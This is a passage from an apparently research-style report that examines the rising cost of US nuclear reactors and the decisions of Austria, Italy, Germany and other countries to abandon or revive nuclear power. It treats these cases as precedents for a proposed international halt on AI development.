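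This weakens the largest estimates of what the world lost. Lang assumed that the early learning rates could have continued until 2015, which would have brought American reactors down to $349 per kilowatt, 9% of their actual cost. That is hard to believe, because a gas plant, a much simpler machine, costs about $1,200 per kilowatt in the same dollars, according to figures in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). In Lang's most optimistic scenario, nuclear power also replaces all the world's coal power and three-quarters of its gas power by 2015, and prevents 9.5 million deaths from 1976 onwards. The scenario assumes each unit of coal power kills more than twice as many people as AI Impacts estimates.

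### How rules, rework and delay raised the cost

In the 1970s, American utilities often began building reactors before they had finished designing them. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?* that some started with as little as 10% of the design complete. The licensing system allowed this because a utility could get a construction permit with a basic safety analysis. The utility needed a second licence to run the finished plant, and in the years between, the regulator could demand changes and often did.

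Many of the demands had good reasons. Designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over reactor regulation, responded with new fire standards. When people discovered a new way for a reactor to fail, the NRC generally required another layer of protection. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst quoted by the Institute for Progress, counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978.

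A design change can be much more expensive in a half-built plant than on a drawing. If the NRC asked for pipes that could survive a stronger earthquake, workers might have to remove installed supports, wait for engineers to design new ones, and fit them around cables that another crew had since put in. In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) reported to Congress that restraints with shock absorbers, costing many thousands of dollars, had replaced simple pipe supports costing several hundred.

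Paperwork slowed the crews further. When two parts got in each other's way at the Diablo Canyon reactors in California, workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times. At an ordinary power station, they would have adjusted one part and carried on. A 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites found that they lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work.

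Reactors came to require far more labour to build. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a typical plant begun in 1967 took 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt of capacity, while plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985 averaged 21.6. Engineering and supervision rose from 1.3 hours per kilowatt in 1967 to 9.2 in 1980.

Construction also took longer. Reactors that received permits in 1966 took about five years to enter service, while those that received them between 1971 and 1974 took about ten. Interest builds up over that time because a reactor earns nothing until it runs. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated the effect of delay assuming that interest rates were five percentage points above inflation and that prices for nuclear parts and labour rose two points faster than inflation. After adjusting for inflation, an eight-year project cost 30% more than its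 overnight cost, which is what it would cost if built instantly, and a twelve-year project cost 48% more. Delay therefore raised costs, but by much less than the extra labour and materials did.

Nuclear regulations proved hard to relax once they were in place. In 1990 the NRC tried to exempt materials that would expose nobody to more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, when the average American receives about 620. Members of Congress, journalists and campaigners protested, and citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. Five states banned such waste from their landfills, and the NRC shelved the policy. When relaxing a rule provokes this much opposition, a regulator has little to gain from doing it, even if the rule does no good.

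### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC ordered safety changes that added an estimated 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of its materials, and builders of plants already under construction had to modify finished work to include them. A co-author of the seven-country study argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the accident sharply raised the cost of those plants, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building as a result. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) also argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the accident halted the fleet's growth.

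The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 is unlikely to have caused the stall in reactor building. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that about 40% of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Costs had also been rising for a decade. They increased by 190% across the 48 reactors that utilities began after 1966 and finished before the accident, according to a 2022 analysis from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The accident made things worse for reactors already under construction, but utilities had stopped ordering new ones before it happened.

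### How much of the rise was regulation

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, made the most careful attempt to separate the causes. Across 107 American plants, they found a learning rate of −115%, which means that costs more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that utilities had built in large numbers, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

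They next divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. New rules and bad planning both create work for engineers and supervisors, and the accounts do not separate the two. Supporters of the regulatory explanation often cite the 72% figure, but it does not show how much of the increase came from regulation.

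Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspectors and quality checks interfering with the work. Research and development contributed another 30% or so, mainly through a new design with a much thicker steel shell, which engineers chose partly for safety. Most of the rest came from worse performance by crews and managers. No rule required this decline, though regulation may have contributed indirectly by damaging morale.

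The 30% figure applies to the cost increase of a single building, which made up 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, over four decades. It leaves out safety rules that raised costs by changing the design. The Institute for Progress wrongly presents it as regulation's minimum share of the cost increase for whole plants between 1976 and 1988. An older study, which the institute also cites, blamed regulation for a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Together, the two findings suggest that regulation was a major cause of the increase in plant costs, and probably the largest before 1979, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share.

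Differences between utilities show how much management mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment compared plants due for completion at around the same time under the same federal regulator. Duke Power built its McGuire reactors in North Carolina for $840 per kilowatt, while the Long Island Lighting Company expected to pay $3,500 at Shoreham in New York. Higher wages and shorter building seasons added 30% to 40% to costs in the Northeast, which would raise McGuire's cost only to about $1,200. Experience explains some of the remaining gap, since a utility's costs fell by 8% to 10% with each site it had already built. Rule changes also came at a worse time for some plants than for others. Even so, a competent utility could evidently build a reactor under the American rules for a fraction of what others paid.

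### Utilities no longer needed the power

From 1960 to 1972, American demand for electricity grew by 7.1% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. Most utilities assumed this growth would continue when they planned new plants. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to 2.6% a year, a rate at which demand takes 27 years to double. Utilities try to keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984, according to Koomey and Hultman.

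American interest rates rose at the same time, peaking at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. This hurt nuclear projects more than others because they borrowed so much for so long. Utilities' finances had also worsened. Almost 80% of utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s. In 1978 Congress passed a law that opened the way for independent companies to sell power to utilities. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, thinks this ended reactor construction, because investors in a competitive market have to pay for cost overruns that utilities used to pass on to customers.

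Weak demand explains why utilities cancelled power stations, but not why they cancelled so many more reactors than coal plants. From 1972 to 1983 they cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units, and they kept planning new coal plants after they had stopped planning reactors. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the main reason was cost. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold since 1971, while that of a coal plant had roughly tripled. If nuclear costs had stayed at their 1970 level, utilities would still have cancelled many projects because they had no customers for the power, but they would probably have kept more reactors and dropped more coal plants.

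Since the late 2000s cheap natural gas has been a bigger obstacle. Recent reactor projects in the United States, France and Finland averaged about $9,000 per kilowatt, and the Cato Institute calculated that at that price nuclear power has a far higher levelised cost than coal or gas. At $4,000, close to what a South Korean company charged for reactors in the United Arab Emirates, nuclear power matches coal but would need a carbon tax of at least $70 a tonne to compete with gas. Cheap gas also led to the closure of working reactors. Physics Today reports that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut in 2019, although its licence ran until 2034.

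### France and South Korea

France began its large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil shock, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. It built 58 of them between 1970 and 2000, at much lower cost than American utilities and 2.6 years faster on average. A single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered them in long series of the same design. EDF saved engineers' improvements for the next series instead of changing the current one.

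But costs also rose in France, where the government strongly backed nuclear power and no accident like Three Mile Island had happened. The official figures understate the rise. According to Koomey and colleagues, the official figure of €73 billion for the French fleet omits €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and €23 billion of interest. French experience supports the claim that stable rules and repeated designs can keep reactors affordable but do not reliably make each one cheaper than the last, which is a more limited claim than nuclear advocates usually make.

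South Korea is the only country in the seven-nation study where reactor costs kept falling. It started with proven foreign designs, and one company designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's reactors. That company also supplied the cost figures, and nobody has independently audited them. Wages are lower than in America, which makes every kind of power plant cheaper to build. A South Korean reactor still costs two to three times as much per kilowatt as a South Korean coal plant.

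The US Navy has built more than 200 nuclear-powered ships under strict safety rules. It reuses designs and finalizes them early, and it has cut the cost of its current submarines from about $2.8 billion to under $2 billion. Nuclear ships still cost much more than conventional ones. The Institute for Progress infers from this record that better management and steadier rules would make American reactors cheaper, but probably would not make electricity very cheap.

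### What Americans gave up

AI Impacts tried to estimate what the United States loses each year because reactors are so expensive to build. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). AI Impacts assumed that a fifth, or 800 terawatt-hours, could switch to nuclear power without major changes to the grid. The estimate also requires a guess at what nuclear power would cost under better regulation.

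One estimate of what nuclear power could cost in the United States starts from a levelised cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, of which about 80%, or $120, is construction. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. Matching that would cut construction to $30 and the total to $60. On the same basis, coal power costs between $70 and $160, and gas between $40 and $70. A second source, more favourable to nuclear power, gives $30 for nuclear and $50 for coal. AI Impacts settled on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour against coal and roughly nothing against gas. Replacing 800 million megawatt-hours of coal power a year would then directly save $16 billion annually.

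Burning coal and gas also pollutes the air and warms the climate. AI Impacts used estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, and valued the damage from carbon dioxide at $51 a tonne.

| Yearly benefit of switching 800 terawatt-hours to nuclear power | If it replaces coal | If it replaces gas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct saving | $16 billion | Close to zero |
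| Early deaths avoided | About 20,000 | About 2,000 |
| Climate damage avoided | About $30 billion | About $20 billion |

The direct saving is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, and that estimate is probably generous. It assumes American builders could match South Korean costs despite paying higher wages. The Cato Institute's figures imply that a reactor at $4,000 per kilowatt would save nothing against coal. Coal's share of American electricity also fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so replacing 800 terawatt-hours of it would mean closing every coal plant in the country. A new reactor today is more likely to compete with gas.

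American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so preventing 20,000 deaths a year would be worth $200 billion a year, far more than the savings on electricity and climate damage combined. The forgone value was therefore very large over the decades when utilities burned coal in place of the reactors they had cancelled. But companies could have captured hardly any of it. A utility that replaced a coal plant with a reactor would have saved thousands of strangers from lung and heart disease and earned nothing for it. Its shareholders looked at building costs, which were usually higher for the reactor.

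### Vogtle and the attempted revival

In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a single licence for building and running a reactor, so that utilities would know the rules before they started. Two projects tested it. Both began construction in 2013 using the AP1000, a new Westinghouse reactor that had fewer parts and came in factory-made modules. The reform partly backfired, because the licence covered a complete design and builders needed further approval for every departure from it. The modules also often arrived late or did not fit. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the design, the NRC had also required new reactors to withstand the impact of an airliner.

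In 2017, Westinghouse went bankrupt and the owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending $9 billion. The Vogtle project in Georgia continued, but cost more than twice its original budget. Its two reactors joined the grid in 2023 and 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. No other American power reactor begun since 1978 has been finished.

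Demand for electricity then began to grow again, partly because of AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres for twenty years from the Three Mile Island reactor that had closed in 2019, so that its owner, Constellation, could afford to restart it. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for Duane Arnold, a reactor in Iowa that closed in 2020. Holtec set out to restart its Palisades reactor in Michigan with a federal loan.

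On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave the commission at most eighteen months to decide on each new reactor and eighteen months to rewrite its rules. It also told the commission to reconsider the principle that plants should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which many critics blame for the steady tightening of safety rules. Changing that principle alone may not achieve much, since every other country and the US Navy also follow it. Trump aimed to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

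By December 2026, no large new reactor had joined the grid as a result of the orders. No large reactor was under construction when Trump signed them, and even in the late 1960s the quickest projects took about four years. The three restarts would together return about 2.2 gigawatts, roughly 2% of existing nuclear capacity.

### Whether anyone decided to stop

Nuclear power is more clearly valuable than supersonic flight, mainly because it can prevent deaths from burning coal. Regulation only partly explains why reactor building stalled. It made reactors much more expensive and pushed utilities towards coal, but weak demand would have ended the boom of the early 1970s anyway. Cheap gas has since made new reactors unattractive, even at costs well below the recent American level.

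It is harder to judge whether anyone intended to stop reactor building. AI Impacts describes the American situation as almost a de facto moratorium, in which no law forbids an activity but approvals are not given. Even that may overstate the government's role, since the NRC did license Vogtle and V.C. Summer, and for most of the preceding decades utilities had not asked it to approve anything. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the rising costs without choosing between them. The NRC may have had no incentive to care whether reactors were built, or opponents of nuclear power may have deliberately used safety rules to stop it. To decide between these, a historian would need to examine what individual regulators wanted in the 1960s and 1970s.

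Some people did want to stop reactors. Local protesters defeated the Bodega Bay plant in the early 1960s, and in 1976 California deliberately barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Nationally, though, opponents never won a vote to end nuclear power, even after Three Mile Island. The public repeatedly insisted on strict safety, as the NRC learned in 1990, but voters can demand safer reactors at almost any price without wanting to get rid of them. The available evidence suggests that American reactor building stalled mostly because of friction, with some deliberate restraint by states and local campaigns. In Germany and Italy, by contrast, governments and voters openly chose to close their reactors.

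The stall has lasted more than forty years, but for most of that time few companies had much to gain by ending it. Once technology companies needed large amounts of new power, they signed contracts to reopen closed reactors, and a president ordered the regulator to change its rules. The industry is recovering slowly, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of an AI halt. It lost skilled workers, suppliers and experienced managers during the years without orders, and changing the rules cannot quickly replace them.

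American rules did not stop other countries from building reactors. France completed most of its reactors after American orders had stopped, and China is now building more than ten at once. But the American rules may have slowed research more widely. AI Impacts cites nuclear power as a case in which one country's rules slowed a whole field, and points out that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. MIRI's proposed halt would also have to stop other countries from using methods that are already public, since developers there could keep training larger models with them.

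## Countries that voted or legislated against nuclear power

Voters or legislators in Austria, Italy and Germany openly decided to do without nuclear power, whereas American reactor building stalled without a vote. The three countries gave up plants that were finished, running or planned. No other civilian cases are closer to the kind of choice that MIRI wants governments to make. Economists have estimated how much money the German decision cost and how many deaths it caused.

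### Austria votes against a finished plant

Austria built its first nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. According to Meadows (1987), the 700-megawatt plant cost 8 billion schillings, and Austria intended to build five more. By the summer of 1978 it was complete and had every permit it needed to start.

Protests had been growing since 1974. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky and the governing Social Democrats wanted to start the plant, as did the business and labour organisations that helped shape Austrian economic policy. The conservative People's Party avoided taking a clear position. Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), a collection of essays by Austrian political scientists, explains that the Social Democrats would have had to take sole responsibility for starting the plant. Kreisky tried and failed to win over individual conservative members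 of parliament, then called a referendum, the country's first since the Second World War.

On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of Austrian voters rejected the nuclear plant. Turnout was 64% and the margin was about 30,000 votes, according to *1974–1978*, a page from hdgö, Austria's museum of contemporary history. On 15 December, parliament passed a law against generating electricity from nuclear fission. Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998) calls it the world's first national ban of this kind.

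Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. This probably affected the close result, but opposition outlasted the campaign. In a poll of 1,500 Austrians in the summer of 1980, 52.5% still opposed starting the plant, according to PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 2.5 percentage points, so the country was still split roughly in half.

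Austrians knew that rejecting the Zwentendorf nuclear plant meant giving something up. PLAGE's *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* recalls that the strongest argument for a yes vote was the money a no would waste. That money was already spent, so the real loss was the electricity, since a finished reactor costs little to run. At 80% of its capacity, Zwentendorf would have produced about 4.9 terawatt-hours a year. Utilities later built a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr to make up for it. At AI Impacts' average of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, replacing the whole output with coal would cause about 120 early deaths a year. The actual figure was probably lower, because the new station had modern filters and Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower.

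Kreisky and his successors kept looking for ways to start the plant, but in March 1985 its shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. The project cost them a total of 14 billion schillings, or €1.02 billion, according to the plant's website, NPP Zwentendorf. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, in which a Soviet reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe, ended any remaining political interest. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law.

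### Italy's two referendums

Italy had operated four nuclear plants since the early 1960s. Italians can use a referendum to repeal all or part of a law, but not to propose a new policy, so after Chernobyl campaigners could not ask voters directly whether the plants should close. In November 1987 they instead asked voters to repeal three technical provisions: the state's power to choose sites over the objections of local authorities, payments to towns that hosted plants, and the national electricity company's right to invest in reactors abroad.

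AI Impacts reports that the anti-nuclear side won between 70% and 80% of the vote on each question. Italian politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power itself and closed the last two operating plants in 1990.

A government elected in 2008 called the earlier decision to abandon nuclear power a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, or roughly €2.5 billion for each year since the referendum. That government wanted to build reactors again, so its estimate deserves some suspicion.

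After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the Italian government suspended its nuclear programme for at least a year, but a referendum was already planned. That June, 94% of those who voted rejected new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). This figure overstates the opposition, because an Italian referendum counts only if more than half the electorate takes part, and supporters of a law often stay at home to defeat its repeal. Turnout was about 55%, and the same ballot included popular questions on water services and on excusing ministers from criminal trials.

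After Italy gave up its reactors, it became one of Europe's largest users of electricity from nuclear plants across its borders, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). These imports made it much easier for the country to do without its own reactors.

### Germany closes working reactors

German opposition began with a local campaign against a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. No company began building a reactor in Germany after 1982, but the country still had seventeen operating in 2010, which supplied a little over a fifth of its electricity.

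Germany's Greens entered the federal government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. After negotiating with the utilities, the coalition amended the Atomic Energy Act in 2002. The amendment banned new commercial reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could generate, allowing a total working life of about 32 years. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the ban on new reactors but extended the lives of existing ones by eight years if they had started before 1980, and by fourteen if they were newer.

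The extension lasted only a few months. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. She then appointed a commission on the ethics of energy supply, and on 30 June 2011 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by 2022. Eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine were to close in stages. The last three shut on 15 April 2023.

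The government also had to compensate the utilities. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the government could withdraw the 2010 extension without paying for the lost years. But the court also ruled that the utilities were owed some compensation for electricity they could no longer generate, though the 2002 law had allowed it. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities a total of €2.4 billion, mostly for that electricity.

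### What the German closures cost

To estimate the effect of the closures, an economist has to work out what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Comparing the years before and after is not enough, because demand, weather, fuel prices and the number of wind turbines also changed. Germany burned much less coal for electricity in 2023, the year it closed its last reactors, but it would probably have burned even less with them running.

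Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects of Germany's reactor closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They collected hourly records of German power stations' output from 2010 to 2017 and used machine learning to predict how each station responds to conditions such as demand and fuel prices. They then compared the predictions with and without the closed reactors. Demand and weather are the same in both cases, so the difference is an estimate of the closures' effect.

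Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Local air pollution rose by about 12%, according to Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The economists' working paper of 2019 gave these annual costs for closing roughly half of Germany's nuclear capacity:

| Effect of the closures | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of running power stations | $1.6 billion |
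| Climate damage | $1.8 billion |
| Early deaths from air pollution | 1,100, valued at $8.7 billion |
| Total cost, before rounding of the items above | $12.2 billion |
| Saving on nuclear waste and accident risk | $0.2 billion |

In the 2022 version, the economists reduced the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution still made up most of that total. They concluded that the phase-out was worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents. Even the top of their range is about a quarter of one percent of Germany's national income.

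The total depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life, which the working paper put at nearly $8 million. But the phase-out also compares unfavourably with the Fukushima accident on deaths alone. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation from the accident, and estimates of future cancer deaths range from none to a few hundred. On the working paper's estimate, Germany's phase-out would cause more deaths than that within months.

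A more serious objection is that the model assumes Germany would have built just as many wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept its reactors. If the closures encouraged that investment, they did less harm than the model estimates. The carbon estimate may also be too high, because European power stations must hold permits for their emissions and the European Union limits the supply. When German coal plants burned more, they used permits that other polluters might have needed, which may have offset part of the damage. Mark Delucchi, a researcher who commented on the working paper for Grist, thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world needs in the long term, as it abandons fossil fuels completely. These objections are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they do little to weaken the finding that coal smoke killed people who would have lived if the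 reactors had stayed open.

Estimates for the whole phase-out vary much more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that also uses hourly data, finds that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 5,800 deaths. WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear campaign group, estimates 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths. It assumes that coal and gas replaced almost all the lost output, but Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a substantial part, so the lower estimates are more credible.

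The closures also raised electricity prices, which increased most German power producers' profits at their customers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The companies that owned reactors lost out, however, and sued over the policy. The people who inhaled the extra smoke were harmed most, and they had no way of knowing they had been affected.

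### Japan's shutdown and deaths in cold weather

Japan had a de facto moratorium on nuclear power after Fukushima, though it never passed a law against it. Its reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections, and regulators and local governors did not allow them to restart. By September 2013 none was running.

Utilities replaced the lost power mainly with imported gas, oil and coal, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to compare electricity use and deaths at similar temperatures but different prices. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their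 homes less.

They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied, which contain 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the total was about 4,500. By comparison, the evacuation around Fukushima killed an estimated 1,232 people.

The Japanese estimate is less secure than the German one. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised the cost of electricity, and some people may have turned down their heating because the government was urging everyone to save power after the disaster. The comparison with the evacuation is also the wrong one, because closing the remaining reactors could prevent another accident but could not undo the first. To judge whether the shutdown was a mistake, the Japanese would have to weigh the cold-weather deaths against the chance of a second disaster, in a country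 where earthquakes are common and regulators had just failed. Even then, the government could have avoided many of those deaths by subsidising heating for poor and elderly people.

### Why France went the other way

Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced France's reactor programme in 1974, the year after the oil shock, without asking parliament to vote on it. A popular slogan was "In France, we do not have oil, but we have ideas."

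Many French people opposed the programme. In 1977 tens of thousands marched on the site of Superphénix, an experimental reactor in the south-east, and a police grenade killed one of them. But protesters had few ways to force a political decision. The government that wanted the reactors also owned EDF and licensed its plants. Citizens could not force a referendum, and district-by-district elections kept small parties out of the National Assembly.

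German opponents had more opportunities to block reactors, because they could challenge them in regional courts and press the state governments that handled licensing. Proportional representation gave the Greens seats in the Bundestag in 1983 with only 5.6% of the vote, and by 1998 they were in government and writing the phase-out law. The French Greens had similar influence on a smaller scale. They joined a coalition in 1997 and demanded the closure of the Superphénix reactor, which the government then closed.

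Political institutions probably mattered more than fuel supplies in these decisions. Germany had plenty of coal and Austria had rivers, but Italy had even less fuel of its own than France and still closed its plants. A public that dislikes a technology may fail to stop it for decades if no court, ballot or coalition gives it the chance. The French case also offers some encouragement to advocates of an AI halt, because a government as insulated as France's was in 1974 could presumably impose limits on AI as abruptly as France imposed reactors.

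### Which decisions survived the gas crisis

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia cut most of its gas deliveries to Europe. The average wholesale price of electricity in Germany that year was about €235 per megawatt-hour, roughly six times the 2019 price. Every working reactor became much more valuable, which makes the crisis a good test of whether countries' decisions against nuclear power would last.

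German law required the country's last three reactors to close on 31 December 2022. The coalition parties could not agree on what to do, so Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered that the reactors run until 15 April 2023 at the latest. At 2022 prices, a full year of their output would have sold for nearly €8 billion. Germany still closed them on the new date, though by then prices had fallen by more than half and the worst of the energy crisis was over. The owners had already received compensation, stopped ordering fuel and planned the demolition, and they did not fight hard to keep the reactors open. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake but has not reopened any reactors.

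In 2003, Belgium passed a law that limited its seven reactors to forty years of operation and banned new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government negotiated to keep two of the reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law. The state now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the five that have closed, from the French company Engie. Prime Minister Bart De Wever drafted laws to force their nationalisation if talks failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides later moved their target date for agreeing the main terms to 12 December 2026.

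Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017 but let the existing ones continue. Parliament voted on 18 June 2026 to lift the ban, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Left-wing and centrist parties then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* reports that the vote will be held on 28 February 2027, and that the right-wing People's Party and the centre-right Radical-Liberals support lifting the ban while the Greens and Social Democrats oppose it.

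Taiwan's government had promised to end nuclear power by 2025, and the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed that May. Days earlier, the opposition-controlled legislature had changed the law to let reactors operate for another twenty years. In a referendum that August, about 74% of those voting supported restarting Maanshan if regulators found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government later judged a restart feasible, subject to inspections lasting up to two years.

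Japan began restarting reactors in 2015. By early 2026 fifteen were back in service, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which belongs to the company that ran the Fukushima plant. The government had aimed to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible, but it now wants reactors to supply about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2040.

Italy's lower house approved a return to nuclear power in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate followed on 23 September by 81 to 51. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but does not authorise any reactors.

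| Country | Earlier decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban, 1978 | Ban in force |
| Germany | Phase-out laws, 2002 and 2011 | All reactors closed |
| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | Government writing rules for new reactors |
| Belgium | Phase-out law, 2003 | Law repealed, two reactors running |
| Switzerland | Ban on new reactors, 2017 | Ban in force until voters decide |
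| Taiwan | Policy of closing all reactors by 2025 | All reactors closed, restart legally possible |
| Japan | No ban, but a shutdown after 2011 | Many reactors restarted |

None of these countries has begun building a new reactor since changing its policy. A parliamentary majority can repeal a ban, but a reactor takes about a decade to build and needs investors willing to risk billions. The Italian government hopes to avoid the cost of large plants by using small modular reactors, which factories would produce in sections. ABC News reports industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a 300-megawatt unit. At €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, small reactors may be no cheaper for their size than the large ones that recently ran over budget. EDF's subsidiary Nuward and several Italian companies want to have one running in Italy by 2035. But Michele Governatori, an adviser at the Italian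 think tank ECCO, expects the new rules mainly to show that private investors have little interest in building reactors.

Reversing decisions against nuclear power had the most practical effect in Belgium and Japan because they still had usable reactors. An AI halt would be closer to their situation, since the chips and training methods would still exist and a developer could begin a large training run soon after a government lifted the restriction. Advocates of a halt could not count on the long delays that have kept Italy without reactors even after its parliament reversed its position.

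### How well these decisions serve as precedents

Austria, Italy and Germany all clearly ended nuclear power on purpose, not as a side effect of safety rules that made reactors unaffordable. Millions of people voted on the question in Austria and Italy, and in Germany governments of both left and right eventually voted for closure.

Germans knowingly accepted higher bills to do without nuclear power, but few can have knowingly accepted the deaths. AI Impacts writes that Germany is willing to accept about a thousand a year, but the estimate of those deaths appeared eight years after the Bundestag voted. Jarvis told Grist that the German debate had been about prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best". The case is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the size of the loss suggests. Austrians had a better idea of what they were giving up, because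 their plant was already built and everyone knew the price.

The effect of legislation is easiest to establish in Germany, where the law closed working reactors that their owners expected to profit from. The bans on new construction probably mattered less, since German utilities had last started building a reactor twenty years before the first ban.

Accidents played a large part in the timing. The Italian votes followed Chernobyl and Fukushima, and after Fukushima Merkel reversed an extension of reactor lifetimes that was only months old. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of an AI halt, because Italians and Germans acted on disasters in other countries that did them little or no physical harm. However, those accidents left everyone else alive to learn from them, and if MIRI is right, a failure of superintelligence might not. Of the three countries, only Austria decided before any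 famous reactor accident, and the margin was less than one percentage point.

These decisions applied only within each country's borders, which helped them last. Italy could refuse reactors while buying French nuclear power, and Germany could import electricity when its own plants fell short. A country could likewise forbid its companies to train powerful AI models while its people used foreign ones. That would keep most of the benefit but do almost nothing to reduce the danger that MIRI describes. A worldwide halt would leave no foreign supplier, so governments would have to maintain it without the imports that made these national bans bearable.

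## How Europe stopped planting genetically modified crops

Austria and Germany ended nuclear power through votes and laws. Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops is harder to trace to particular decisions or dates, because the European Union (EU) has never banned them. Farmers there may plant one type of GM maize, but hardly any outside Spain do. Shoppers, supermarkets and governments all contributed to this, and how useful the case is as a precedent depends on which of them mattered most.

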